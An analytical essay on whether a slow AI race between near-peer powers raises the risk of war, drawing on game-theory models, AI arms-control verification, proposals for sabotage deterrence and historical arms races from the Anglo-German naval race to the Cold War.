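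Speed is the main difficulty for this view. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Then, before the last of the newest American missile submarines entered service, the fleet would face sensors that planners had not expected until long after its retirement. Countermeasures may exist, but a navy needs years to build them. Fearon accepts that such delays could matter, and that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence could be dangerous in itself. So even if he is right in the long run, racing alone could bring large gains for a few years at a time.

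### Repeated rounds and hidden cheating

Rivals in a slow takeoff choose repeatedly whether to race, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries hold back until one catches the other cheating, after which both race for good. Each country values the next round at a fraction d of the current one. This discount factor is low if leaders are impatient or think the competition may soon end. A country that keeps the agreement scores 4 in every round. A country that cheats scores 5 for the k rounds before its rival finds out, and 2 in every round after that.

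The k rounds of hidden cheating make up 1 − d^k of the total weight, and all later rounds make up d^k. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating if 4 ≥ 5(1 − d^k) + 2d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3. This means d must be at least 0.33 if the rival finds out after one round, and at least 0.69 if it takes three. A larger reward for racing alone makes restraint harder to sustain.

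| Lowest d that sustains restraint | Found out after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone scores 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Racing alone scores 5 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Racing alone scores 7 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A slow takeoff helps sustain restraint in two ways. Each round of cheating is worth less because a rival that finds out can still catch up, and d is higher because more rounds lie ahead. If leaders discount the future only because the competition might end, a contest with an expected length of four rounds has a d of 0.75, and one of 20 rounds has a d of 0.95. With a score of 5 for racing alone, restraint can survive three rounds of hidden cheating in the shorter contest and 21 in the longer one.

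The figure of 21 is too optimistic because it assumes that a cheater loses its whole advantage as soon as its rival finds out. If the cheater instead keeps enough of a lead to score 3.8 in every later round, restraint in the longer contest is sustainable only if cheating stays hidden for no more than three rounds. If it scores 4 or more, no amount of patience can sustain restraint. An agreement between near-peers therefore depends heavily on whether the honest side can catch up after it discovers a violation.

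The extra rounds must also come from a longer contest. If developers instead release models twice as often, the number of remaining rounds doubles, but so does the number of rounds for which cheating stays hidden, and the two effects cancel out.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also fails if both countries know which round is the last. Both race in that round because no later round remains in which to punish them. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A shared belief that superintelligence would arrive in a particular year could have this effect even if the belief were wrong.

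Longer contests also leave more time for mistakes. If each round carries a 5 per cent chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19 per cent over four rounds and 64 per cent over 20. Under the rule above, a single false alarm ends restraint for good. Rivals in a long contest would need a more forgiving rule, such as racing for a few rounds after a suspected violation and then returning to restraint, although this milder punishment would deter cheating less.

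### Why bargaining can end in war

Rivals that keep arming might still settle their disputes peacefully. Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" examines why they sometimes don't. War is costly, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war over something worth 100, and the war would cost each 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

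States may fail to agree because each has private information. If each state believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. They could compare evidence, but both have reasons to bluff, and some evidence loses its value when a state reveals it. For example, if a government proved it could break into its rival's command network, the rival would learn what to repair. Military AI seems likely to make this problem worse because much of it is software that outsiders cannot inspect.

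The other reason is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Robert Powell developed this point in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), in which large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to fail even when both sides have complete information. Suppose the dispute is now over 100 a year, and a war would settle it permanently but cost each side 10 a year. The declining state has an even chance of winning today and values each year at 90 per cent of the one before. Fighting now would give it an average of 40 a year after costs. If it waits, its rival can offer it the full 100 this year but, from next year, cannot credibly promise more than the declining state could then get by fighting.

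On these numbers, the declining state prefers war if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than about 7 percentage points within a year. A fall from 50 to 20 per cent in one year would therefore lead to war. If the same fall took ten years, at 3 points a year, the rival could always offer enough to keep the peace. This is one of the clearest advantages of a slow takeoff. (A state with a brief decisive lead might be tempted to strike before losing it, but near-peers have no such lead.)

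Patience makes an arms agreement easier to sustain in one model, but makes a declining state more willing to fight in the other. If the state valued next year only half as much as this one, it would accept even the sudden fall to 20 per cent, because it would care less about the weak years ahead. Nuclear weapons weaken the motive for war in both cases. If war did 70 worth of damage to each side, even the two overconfident states would expect to gain nothing from it. They could still misjudge how far they can push each other in a crisis.

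### Inspection and secrecy

Inspections could expose cheating sooner, but states often refuse them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an inspector who comes to confirm that an army lacks one weapon may learn which others it has.

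The repeated game can show how much exposure the agreement can withstand. Suppose that, without inspections, a country takes three rounds to discover cheating, so d must be at least 0.69 for the agreement to hold. Inspections reduce this to one round, but the secrets they expose lower each country's payoff by x in every round that the agreement lasts. The requirement becomes d ≥ 1/(3 − x). If x is 1, d must be at least 0.5, so inspections make the agreement easier to sustain. If x is 1.5, the requirement is 0.67, and inspections hardly help. If x is 2, the losses from exposure cancel the agreement's gains, leaving the countries no better off than if they raced.

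Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for Perry World House and RAND, argue that two properties of AI make inspections a security risk for the inspected country. Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors have to look closely. AI is also used throughout the economy and armed forces, so a close look exposes a great deal. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about tanks or aircraft, but AI inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of properties a "dead zone" for arms control.

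Katzke and Futerman accept that an agreement covering all AI is unlikely to work, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. A government could protect other secrets by keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run its military AI. This is plausible for a single huge project. In a slow takeoff, however, near-peers would compete by gradually improving general-purpose systems that both their companies and armed forces use every day. By Katzke and Futerman's own reasoning, an agreement is less likely to work in that case.

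Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise. A small group of leading states and companies would agree to put digital markers in military systems, run those systems on separate hardware and make their decisions open to audit. Governments have made military technology distinct from civilian technology before, though not always for this purpose. By the 1970s, the superpowers were putting nuclear missiles in hardened underground silos in remote areas while space rockets still launched from above ground, so the two were easy to tell apart. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from regulated markets.

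The plan's weakness is that a cheat could leave off the marker and use a civilian model for military planning. Vaynman and Volpe accept that an agreement would work only if secret advantages were small and short-lived, which in the repeated game means a low score for racing alone and a low k. They also say that inspections must not weaken the participants by exposing company secrets. A slow takeoff between near-peers makes the secret advantages smaller but does not protect company secrets during inspections.

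### What inspectors could check

Computer chips are the most promising thing to monitor. Miles Brundage notes in his essay for Perry World House and RAND that frontier AI requires huge numbers of advanced chips, and that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate the supply. Large data centres also need a lot of money and electricity, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country has and ask it to account for how it used that power. Because a chip can perform only so many calculations per second, the computing power left unexplained would be the most the country could have used for secret work. Special hardware might also confirm that an approved system had not changed, without revealing how it worked.

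Brundage sees three gaps in this approach. A country may secretly control a data centre abroad, the outward signs of computing do not show whether the work is civilian or military, and better algorithms can get more from the same chips. Eric Drexler, a technologist, says that algorithmic improvements have already undermined forecasts based on hardware. Katzke and Futerman warn that control would become harder if developers could spread the training of a large model across many sites.

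Counting chips therefore suits an agreement on the size of the largest training runs better than one on military use. It could show that neither side was secretly building a much larger model, but an agreement to keep AI out of certain weapons would need inspectors much closer to the weapons. Brundage thinks verification is feasible for frontier systems, though not for the many smaller ones, and notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. A slow takeoff could allow enough time for that work if governments began early.

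### Whether uncertainty helps

Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that uncertainty should push rivals towards cooperation. Governments cannot know what next year's AI will do, what their rivals have built or stolen, or whether a system that works in the laboratory will work against an enemy. For example, Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation spent years inside critical American infrastructure before anyone discovered them in 2023. Since nobody can be confident of winning, he thinks states should seek arrangements that leave everyone secure. He proposes verification that confirms compliance without revealing technical details, and a "late pivot" in which states compete at first and later use AI to build defences on a huge scale.

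Kreps, who argues for speeding up development, treats uncertainty as the main danger. She compares the years before human-level AI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her essay for Perry World House and RAND, she adds that human-level AI could forecast how a crisis might develop and give rivals a similar picture of the consequences.

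The two arguments partly concern different kinds of ignorance. Doubt about who would win lowers the expected reward for racing alone, which favours restraint. Doubt about what a rival is doing reduces trust and lets cheating stay hidden for longer. The same secrecy produces both, so governments can't easily have only the helpful kind. Ignorance also doesn't always make leaders cautious. In Fearon's 1995 argument, it allows two states to both believe that they will probably win. Drexler's reasoning works best for leaders who recognise how little they know. None of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting the future or knowing the best policy. This is somewhat encouraging, though people may be less modest in a crisis than in an interview.

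Kreps's proposal also assumes that governments and companies can see roughly how far others have got, through published test results or estimates of computing power. She admits that a state that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage. A close race gives states more reason for secrecy, so speeding up could destroy the openness her proposal depends on.

Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. One of his examples is a "flash war", in which the two sides' automated systems react to each other and cause great harm before anyone can intervene. Cold War governments had many years to develop ideas about deterrence and open communication channels, whereas the lead in AI can change within weeks or months.

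Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps expects human-level AI in 15 to 30 years, so acceleration could spare the world decades of ambiguity. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the period of ambiguity will be short anyway, and acceleration would mainly reduce the time available to agree on standards and check compliance. His argument is stronger if timelines are short, while hers depends on both long timelines and unusual openness.

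### Threats of sabotage

Rivals that cannot verify an agreement might deter each other instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The reasoning, as summarised in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, is that a state building superintelligence will either control it, which threatens its rivals, or lose control of it, which threatens everyone. Either outcome gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage may be enough to stop a state from trying. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the likely methods as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

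Applied to the earlier games, the proposal lowers the reward for racing alone. Suppose racing alone scores 5 if the rival does nothing and 2 if the rival wrecks the project. A one-in-three chance of successful sabotage brings the average down to 4, the same as mutual restraint. At two in three, the average is 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the trust dilemma in the first table. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also notes in the proposal's favour that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

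Several objections concern the cost to the saboteur, which the calculation leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security, aided by AI, could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. That would leave only the threat of missile attacks, a dangerously unstable situation. A rival could avoid this by leaving its data centres exposed, but Karl Mueller, writing for Perry World House and RAND, doubts that the United States could easily do so. Its AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies.

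Mueller also examines how a state could deter such sabotage, and his analysis suggests that sabotage might be quite frequent. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker that expects to go unidentified. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might welcome a setback to both programmes. Frequent small attacks would slow AI development, but each would carry some risk of escalation. Drexler describes an extreme case in which a state that believes it is losing explodes nuclear weapons at high altitude off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centres far inland without killing people directly, and the attacker would hope for a limited response.

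Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. On this view, threats of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends them, and governments should try to make them stable. This is a fair answer to people who object to the threats in principle, but Mueller points out that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results and try to use them better. And if Fearon is right that AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival's lead would rarely justify the risk of attacking.

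The proposal fits a slow takeoff particularly badly. It works best when a rival is about to cross a recognisable line, but in a slow takeoff each new model would be only a little more threatening than the last. A government that announced a precise limit would invite its rival to stop just short of it. Mueller notes this problem with explicit red lines in general. If the limit were vague, the rival might cross it without realising, and both governments would face a crisis over a model that looked much like the one before.

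## What past arms races led to

A game model can show why two governments might keep arming for years, but not how often such contests have ended in war. To estimate that, political scientists usually start with a list of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They then compare how often these disputes became wars with and without a preceding arms race.

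### Disputes that became wars

Michael Wallace's 1979 study covered 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each pair of states, he multiplied their rates of military buildup to get a score that was meant to be high only if both were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with high scores, but only 3 of the other 71.

Miller (2025), a political scientist who uses this debate to teach statistics, gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Wallace never published his measure, and others could not reproduce it. Multiplying two countries' growth rates can also score a one-sided build-up almost as high as a mutual one. If both countries increase spending by 10 per cent a year, the product is 100, and if one increases it by 30 per cent and the other by 3, it is 90. The largest problem is that Wallace split each big war into pairs of opponents, so a war with three countries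 on one side and two on the other would count six times. Most of his evidence came from the two world wars, including a Soviet-Japanese case from 1945, when the war had been going on for years.

Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with stricter rules. He counted a mutual build-up only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year in the three years before the dispute, and he avoided counting the same war many times. In one of his tables, 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of 73 without one. If arms races had no connection with war, chance would still produce a gap this large about 30 per cent of the time. But 13 cases are too few to show that no connection exists. If two more of them had ended in war, the result would have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

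Susan Sample then combined the rival measures and lists of disputes. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) reports a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation whichever measure or list she used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. When she applied Diehl's measure to all militarised disputes between major states, for example, she found a link that would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000. Miller has since run a similar test on newer data about strategic rivals, although he warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished.

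| Share of disputes that became wars | After an arms race | Without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In the last two rows, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race had come first. Even so, roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed arms races did not become wars, and more than half of the wars Sample studied had no arms race before them. Lewis Fry Richardson, the British mathematician who pioneered the study of arms races, noted that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He thought they had probably missed some.

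Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. This suggests that a long contest remains dangerous even after the rivals get through one dispute. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a longer window will include more wars between any two hostile countries, whether or not they are racing.

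*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) reports the result that matters most for the United States and China. It found that mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. Among major states, this pattern disappeared after the Second World War. Arms races between great powers may have become safer, or these states may have fought too few wars after 1945 for a statistical test to detect the pattern.

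### The race or the rivalry

All of these tests start with disputes, so they miss any dispute that an arms race prevented. Suppose that 100 pairs of states race and have 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars, while 100 similar pairs do not race and have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. Racing seems three times as dangerous when measured by the share of disputes that become wars (30 per cent against 10), even though the pairs that race have fewer wars.

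Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races separately from disputes. They found that, among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, those in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than those that were not. This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that arming keeps the peace, at least for the conventional arms races the study covers.

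The possibility that hostility causes both the race and the war is harder to rule out. Suppose that 30 per cent of disputes between bitter rivals become wars, and 5 per cent of those between mild rivals, whether or not they race first. Bitter rivals have 100 disputes, half of them after an arms race, and mild rivals have 400, a tenth of them after an arms race. Then 17 of the 90 disputes after an arms race become wars (19 per cent), as do 33 of the other 410 (8 per cent). These invented figures are close to the real ones in the table, although arms races cause none of the wars in the example.

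Gibler and colleagues tried to correct for this by modeling the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes, and they still found a link with arms races. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl were still arguing, in "Just Part of the Game?", that researchers should study arms races as part of the rivalries in which they occur. Researchers still disagree about whether the race is a cause of war or a symptom of the hostility behind it. If the race is only a symptom, a treaty that limits AI weapons but does not address the quarrel will not do much to prevent war.

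An arms race could also be one of several factors that together make war more likely. In *The Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez compares pairs of states that fought at least one war with pairs that never did. Where territory dominated their relations, war was more likely if both sides had outside allies, if they kept returning to the same territorial disputes, if they were long-standing rivals and if they had an arms race. The more of these factors were present, the more likely war was. The United States and China have no territorial dispute with each other, but China claims Taiwan and the United States arms it, and much of this list applies to them because of that dispute.

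Long rivalries also produce repeated crises, and earlier crises seem to affect later ones. In a 1983 study, Russell Leng followed six pairs of evenly matched states through three successive crises each and found that they tended to bargain more coercively from one crisis to the next. A leader who had backed down in one crisis was likely to conclude that he should have been tougher. Colaresi and Thompson (2002), in *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, start from the idea that conflict works differently within a rivalry than outside one. In a companion article, "Hot Spots or Hot Hands?", they reported that past crises between the same opponents make further escalation more likely. A more recent study, *Precrisis military hostility and escalation in international crises*, found that hostility before a crisis is a good predictor of how the crisis will unfold, even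 after accounting for the states' earlier history.

If so, a tense decade is worse than ten separate tense years. But the same selection problem applies, because states with a deep quarrel have more crises and more dangerous ones. The United States and the Soviet Union are an important exception to Leng's pattern, since their crises became less frequent after 1962.

### Equal and unequal powers

Whether two equals are more likely to fight than a strong state and a weak one is a separate question, with good arguments on both sides. Equals may each think they can win, while a much weaker state will usually give way. But equals may be cautious because neither can expect an easy victory.

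A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, in *The War Ledger* (1980), compared the strongest powers over successive periods, measuring power by national output. They found no wars in the 4 cases where the powers were unequal, and none in the 6 where they were equal and stayed in the same order. Of the 10 cases where one power was overtaking the other, 5 led to war. On this evidence, parity is dangerous mainly when one power is overtaking the other. Closely matched AI powers could overtake each other often, but *The War Ledger* studied shifts between whole economies over many years, which matter much more than having the best AI model for a few months. Ten cases are also too few to support a precise estimate.

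Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) has a far larger sample, covering every pair of states in every year from 1816 to 1965. Bremer found that war was more likely when neither side was overwhelmingly stronger, but this ranked only fifth among the six conditions he considered important. Sharing a border came first, followed by the absence of an alliance, of advanced economies and of democracy. The United States and China share no border, which on this ranking makes war between them much less likely.

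In 1972, David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that a more even spread of power among all the major powers together was associated with less war in the nineteenth century but more war in the twentieth. This is a reason not to treat any of these patterns as a law.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would risk its naval superiority by fighting it, and would therefore treat Germany with more respect. He did not expect to match the British navy. Britain responded by building faster. In 1906 it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than existing battleships that it made them largely obsolete, including Britain's own. Both countries now had to start almost from the beginning, which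 gave Germany a chance to catch up.

In 1909, after a public panic about German shipbuilding, Britain ordered eight of the new ships in a single year. Its government could raise taxes to pay for them. Germany's central government had much less power to tax, and its army needed money too, because Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905. The two countries tried to negotiate in 1912, but Britain refused to promise neutrality in a European war, as Germany wanted. Germany then shifted its spending to the army. In early 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. By August 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17.

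The naval race between Britain and Germany ended peacefully because Germany could not afford to keep up. Relations improved a little, and the two governments worked together to contain the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. They still went to war in 1914, for reasons that had little to do with battleships. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, Russia mobilised to support the Serbs, and Germany's war plan required it to defeat France quickly, through Belgium, before Russia was ready.

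The naval race still contributed to the war. To concentrate its ships against Germany, Britain moved battleships out of the Mediterranean and relied on France to guard that sea, which made it harder for Britain to stay out of a war between France and Germany. Germany also put the money it saved on ships into a more dangerous arms race on land. Russia planned to complete a huge expansion of its army by 1917, and German generals argued that a war would be better sooner than later. Robert Powell's bargaining model describes this fear of a declining position. AI rivals may likewise stop competing in one technology because they have found something more urgent to build.

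### A naval treaty that held for 14 years

Another naval race began as soon as the First World War ended, this time among the United States, Britain and Japan. It ended in 1922, when the three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington limiting the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, including some still under construction, and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. In return for accepting a lower limit, Japan got a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

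The negotiators had some advantages that AI negotiators would lack. A battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch, so the treaty could work without inspectors. Rivals would have discovered cheating long before it changed the balance, which makes restraint easier to sustain in the repeated game. The United States also had an advantage that a treaty can't guarantee, because its codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew how low a ratio Tokyo would accept.

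Naval competition shifted to what the Washington treaty didn't limit. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies began building cruisers up to the maximum size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines. By then many Japanese officers resented the unequal ratio set by treaty, and in 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the largest battleship in the world behind screens that hid the work.

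Japan attacked Pearl Harbor five years after the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed. Critics have said that the treaty gave the democracies a false sense of security, but without it the United States, Britain and Japan might have spent the 1920s in a race that none of them wanted. The treaty held while Japan's civilian governments thought it served them. Cheating was still fairly easy to detect when the treaty failed, but Japan's aims had changed.

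### Crises between nuclear powers

The Cold War is the closest parallel to a long AI race between near-peers, but it is not clear that the weapons caused it. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, David Holloway asks whether the nuclear arms race was instead a product of Cold War tension. He notes that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all decided to build the bomb during the Second World War, before the Cold War began.

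The worst crises of the US-Soviet arms race came in its first 17 years. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the United States and Britain supplied the city by air instead of trying to force a way through. In 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other for hours at a checkpoint in Berlin. The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. American planners did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, or that the submarines the US Navy was trying to force to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes.

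The Cuban missile crisis led the American and Soviet governments to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and to agree that year to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Crises became rarer but still occurred. In September 1983, weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. That November, some Soviet officials appear to have feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack.

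Historians disagree about how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to war in 1983. Historian Francis Gavin, writing for the Cato Institute, says the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. If he is right, the contest was dangerous for about 17 years, and the rivals then learned to manage it. But if 1983 was as serious as some people believe, what they learned faded within a generation.

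Scholars also disagree about why no war came. Avey (2023) notes that many people at the start of the nuclear age expected a nuclear war soon unless governments banned or jointly controlled the bomb. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and even conventional wars between nuclear-armed states have been extremely rare. The usual explanation is that the weapons made leaders careful. John Mueller rejects this in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*. His later book *Retreat from Doomsday* argues, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent a third. The blog also credits luck, occasional skilful diplomacy and informal rules between the superpowers.

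If deterrence kept the peace, AI could threaten that peace by making hidden missiles easier to find. Another possible explanation is that leaders remembered the Second World War, but hardly anyone now in power does.

### Safety traded for readiness

The airborne alert is the clearest Cold War case of an arms race eroding safety. American commanders worried that a surprise missile attack would destroy their bombers on the ground, so from around 1960 they kept some B-52s armed with thermonuclear bombs in the air at all times. This reduced one risk, since a country whose bombers can survive an attack has less reason to fire first. But it also put armed aircraft at risk of crashing on thousands of flights, many of which involved mid-air refuelling.

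The nuclear arms race of the Cold War led to several accidents with nuclear weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a US bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain, killing seven men. The conventional explosives in two of its four nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover another bomb from the sea.

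Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, tried to end the flights in 1966. By then the United States had missiles in underground silos and on submarines, so it no longer depended on bombers to retaliate. The military chiefs objected, and the air force kept four bombers a day in the air as a compromise. One of these caught fire and crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, again spreading plutonium. The United States then stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert.

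The location made this accident especially dangerous. Thule had a radar that would give the first warning of a Soviet missile attack, and the bomber was there partly to check that the base still existed. Political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) points out that a nuclear explosion at the base, with communications cut, could have looked like the start of such an attack. The bomber's flight, meant to guard against a surprise attack, could therefore have caused a false alarm.

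This case both supports and limits the claim that close rivals cut back on safety. The United States accepted risks in the air that it would not have accepted in peacetime without a rival. But it gave up the practice when the military benefit had fallen and the accidents had made the danger obvious, while the Soviet Union was still catching up in missiles. That fits the game models, in which the damage depends on how much advantage a competitor loses by being careful. Ending the practice took seven years, several crashes and a fight inside the government. Safety devices on the bombs and luck kept the crashes from destroying a city.

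### Partial settlement in 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, so that both would remain open to retaliation. Each side used its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

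The agreements came 27 years after the first atomic bomb and only once the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. While the United States was far ahead, it had little reason to accept a freeze, which would have locked in the Soviet Union's inferiority. This is good evidence that parity makes settlement possible, although parity was not the only cause. Both governments also wanted to save money, and satellites had recently allowed them to count launchers without inspectors.

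The 1972 arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were partial, like the naval treaty of 1922. They froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries later added thousands of warheads. The limits on missile defence lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The arms race therefore continued, but in a narrower and more predictable form. Rivals in AI might manage something similar without trusting each other enough for a full agreement.

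### How risk adds up over the years

A long race can be more dangerous than a short one even if each year of it is safer. If the chance of war each year is r, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance is 9.6 per cent over ten years and 18.2 per cent over twenty. Ten years at 2 per cent are about as dangerous as twenty years at 1 per cent.

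| Chance of war in a year | Total over 10 years | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Constant at 2% | 18.3% | 33.2% |
| Starts at 2%, falls by a tenth each year | 12.3% | 16.2% |
| Starts at 1%, rises by a tenth each year | 14.8% | 44.2% |

Whether a long race is safer than a short one depends on how much more dangerous each year of the short one would be. A ten-year race with a 1 per cent annual risk of war has the same total risk as a two-year race with an annual risk of about 4.9 per cent. If a two-year sprint to superintelligence would have a higher annual risk than that, the ten-year race is less likely to lead to war. This calculation leaves out whatever happens when the race ends.

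Whether the yearly risk rises or falls matters more than where it starts. In the table's third row, where it falls, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent however long the contest lasts, because the later years add so little. One could hope for this pattern if rivals learn as the superpowers did after the Cuban missile crisis, by setting up direct links and finding out what the other side will not tolerate. In the fourth row, where the yearly risk rises, the second decade is far more dangerous than the first.

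Automation could make a great-power war more likely. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that the risk of such a war was high during the Cold War, even though none broke out. In their view, the superpowers managed the risk, sometimes only barely, because they could talk to each other, had hours to make decisions, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and had some room to restrain or disown the smaller allies who fought on their behalf. Kempkey and colleagues expect autonomous weapons and faster decisions to reduce that room, and fake images and disinformation to make communication in a crisis less reliable. They add that 61 conflicts involving at least one state were under way in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, so great powers have many smaller wars to be drawn into. They acknowledge that AI might also help manage crises. Petrov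 had only minutes to decide whether his equipment was wrong, and a system that responded automatically would check for such an error only if someone had anticipated it.

The Cold War record is weak evidence about the yearly risk of war. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of 40 years without a war is about 45 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year it is about 13 per cent. The chance falls below one in twenty only if the yearly risk is above roughly 7 per cent. The record is therefore compatible both with a risk close to zero and with one high enough to make war probable within a generation.

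Most of the danger comes in crises, which a constant yearly rate also fails to show. If Kennedy's lower estimate was right, those two weeks in October 1962 carried as much risk as 40 years at 1 per cent a year. If a rivalry has four crises in 20 years, each with a 5 per cent chance of war, the total chance of war is 18.5 per cent. If each crisis makes the next one worse, so that the chances are 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, the total is 42 per cent. Colaresi and Thompson's question about repeated crises therefore matters at least as much as the length of the contest.

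### Few cases, and arms that could be counted

Only a handful of great-power arms races have taken place since 1816, and the famous ones are not a fair sample. The race before 1914 is well known because a world war followed. Far fewer people have heard of the race between Britain and France to build ironclad warships around 1860, which did not lead to war. The Cold War has the opposite bias. If the Cuban missile crisis had led to a full nuclear war, there might be few historians left to record it, so the surviving record is likely to understate the risk.

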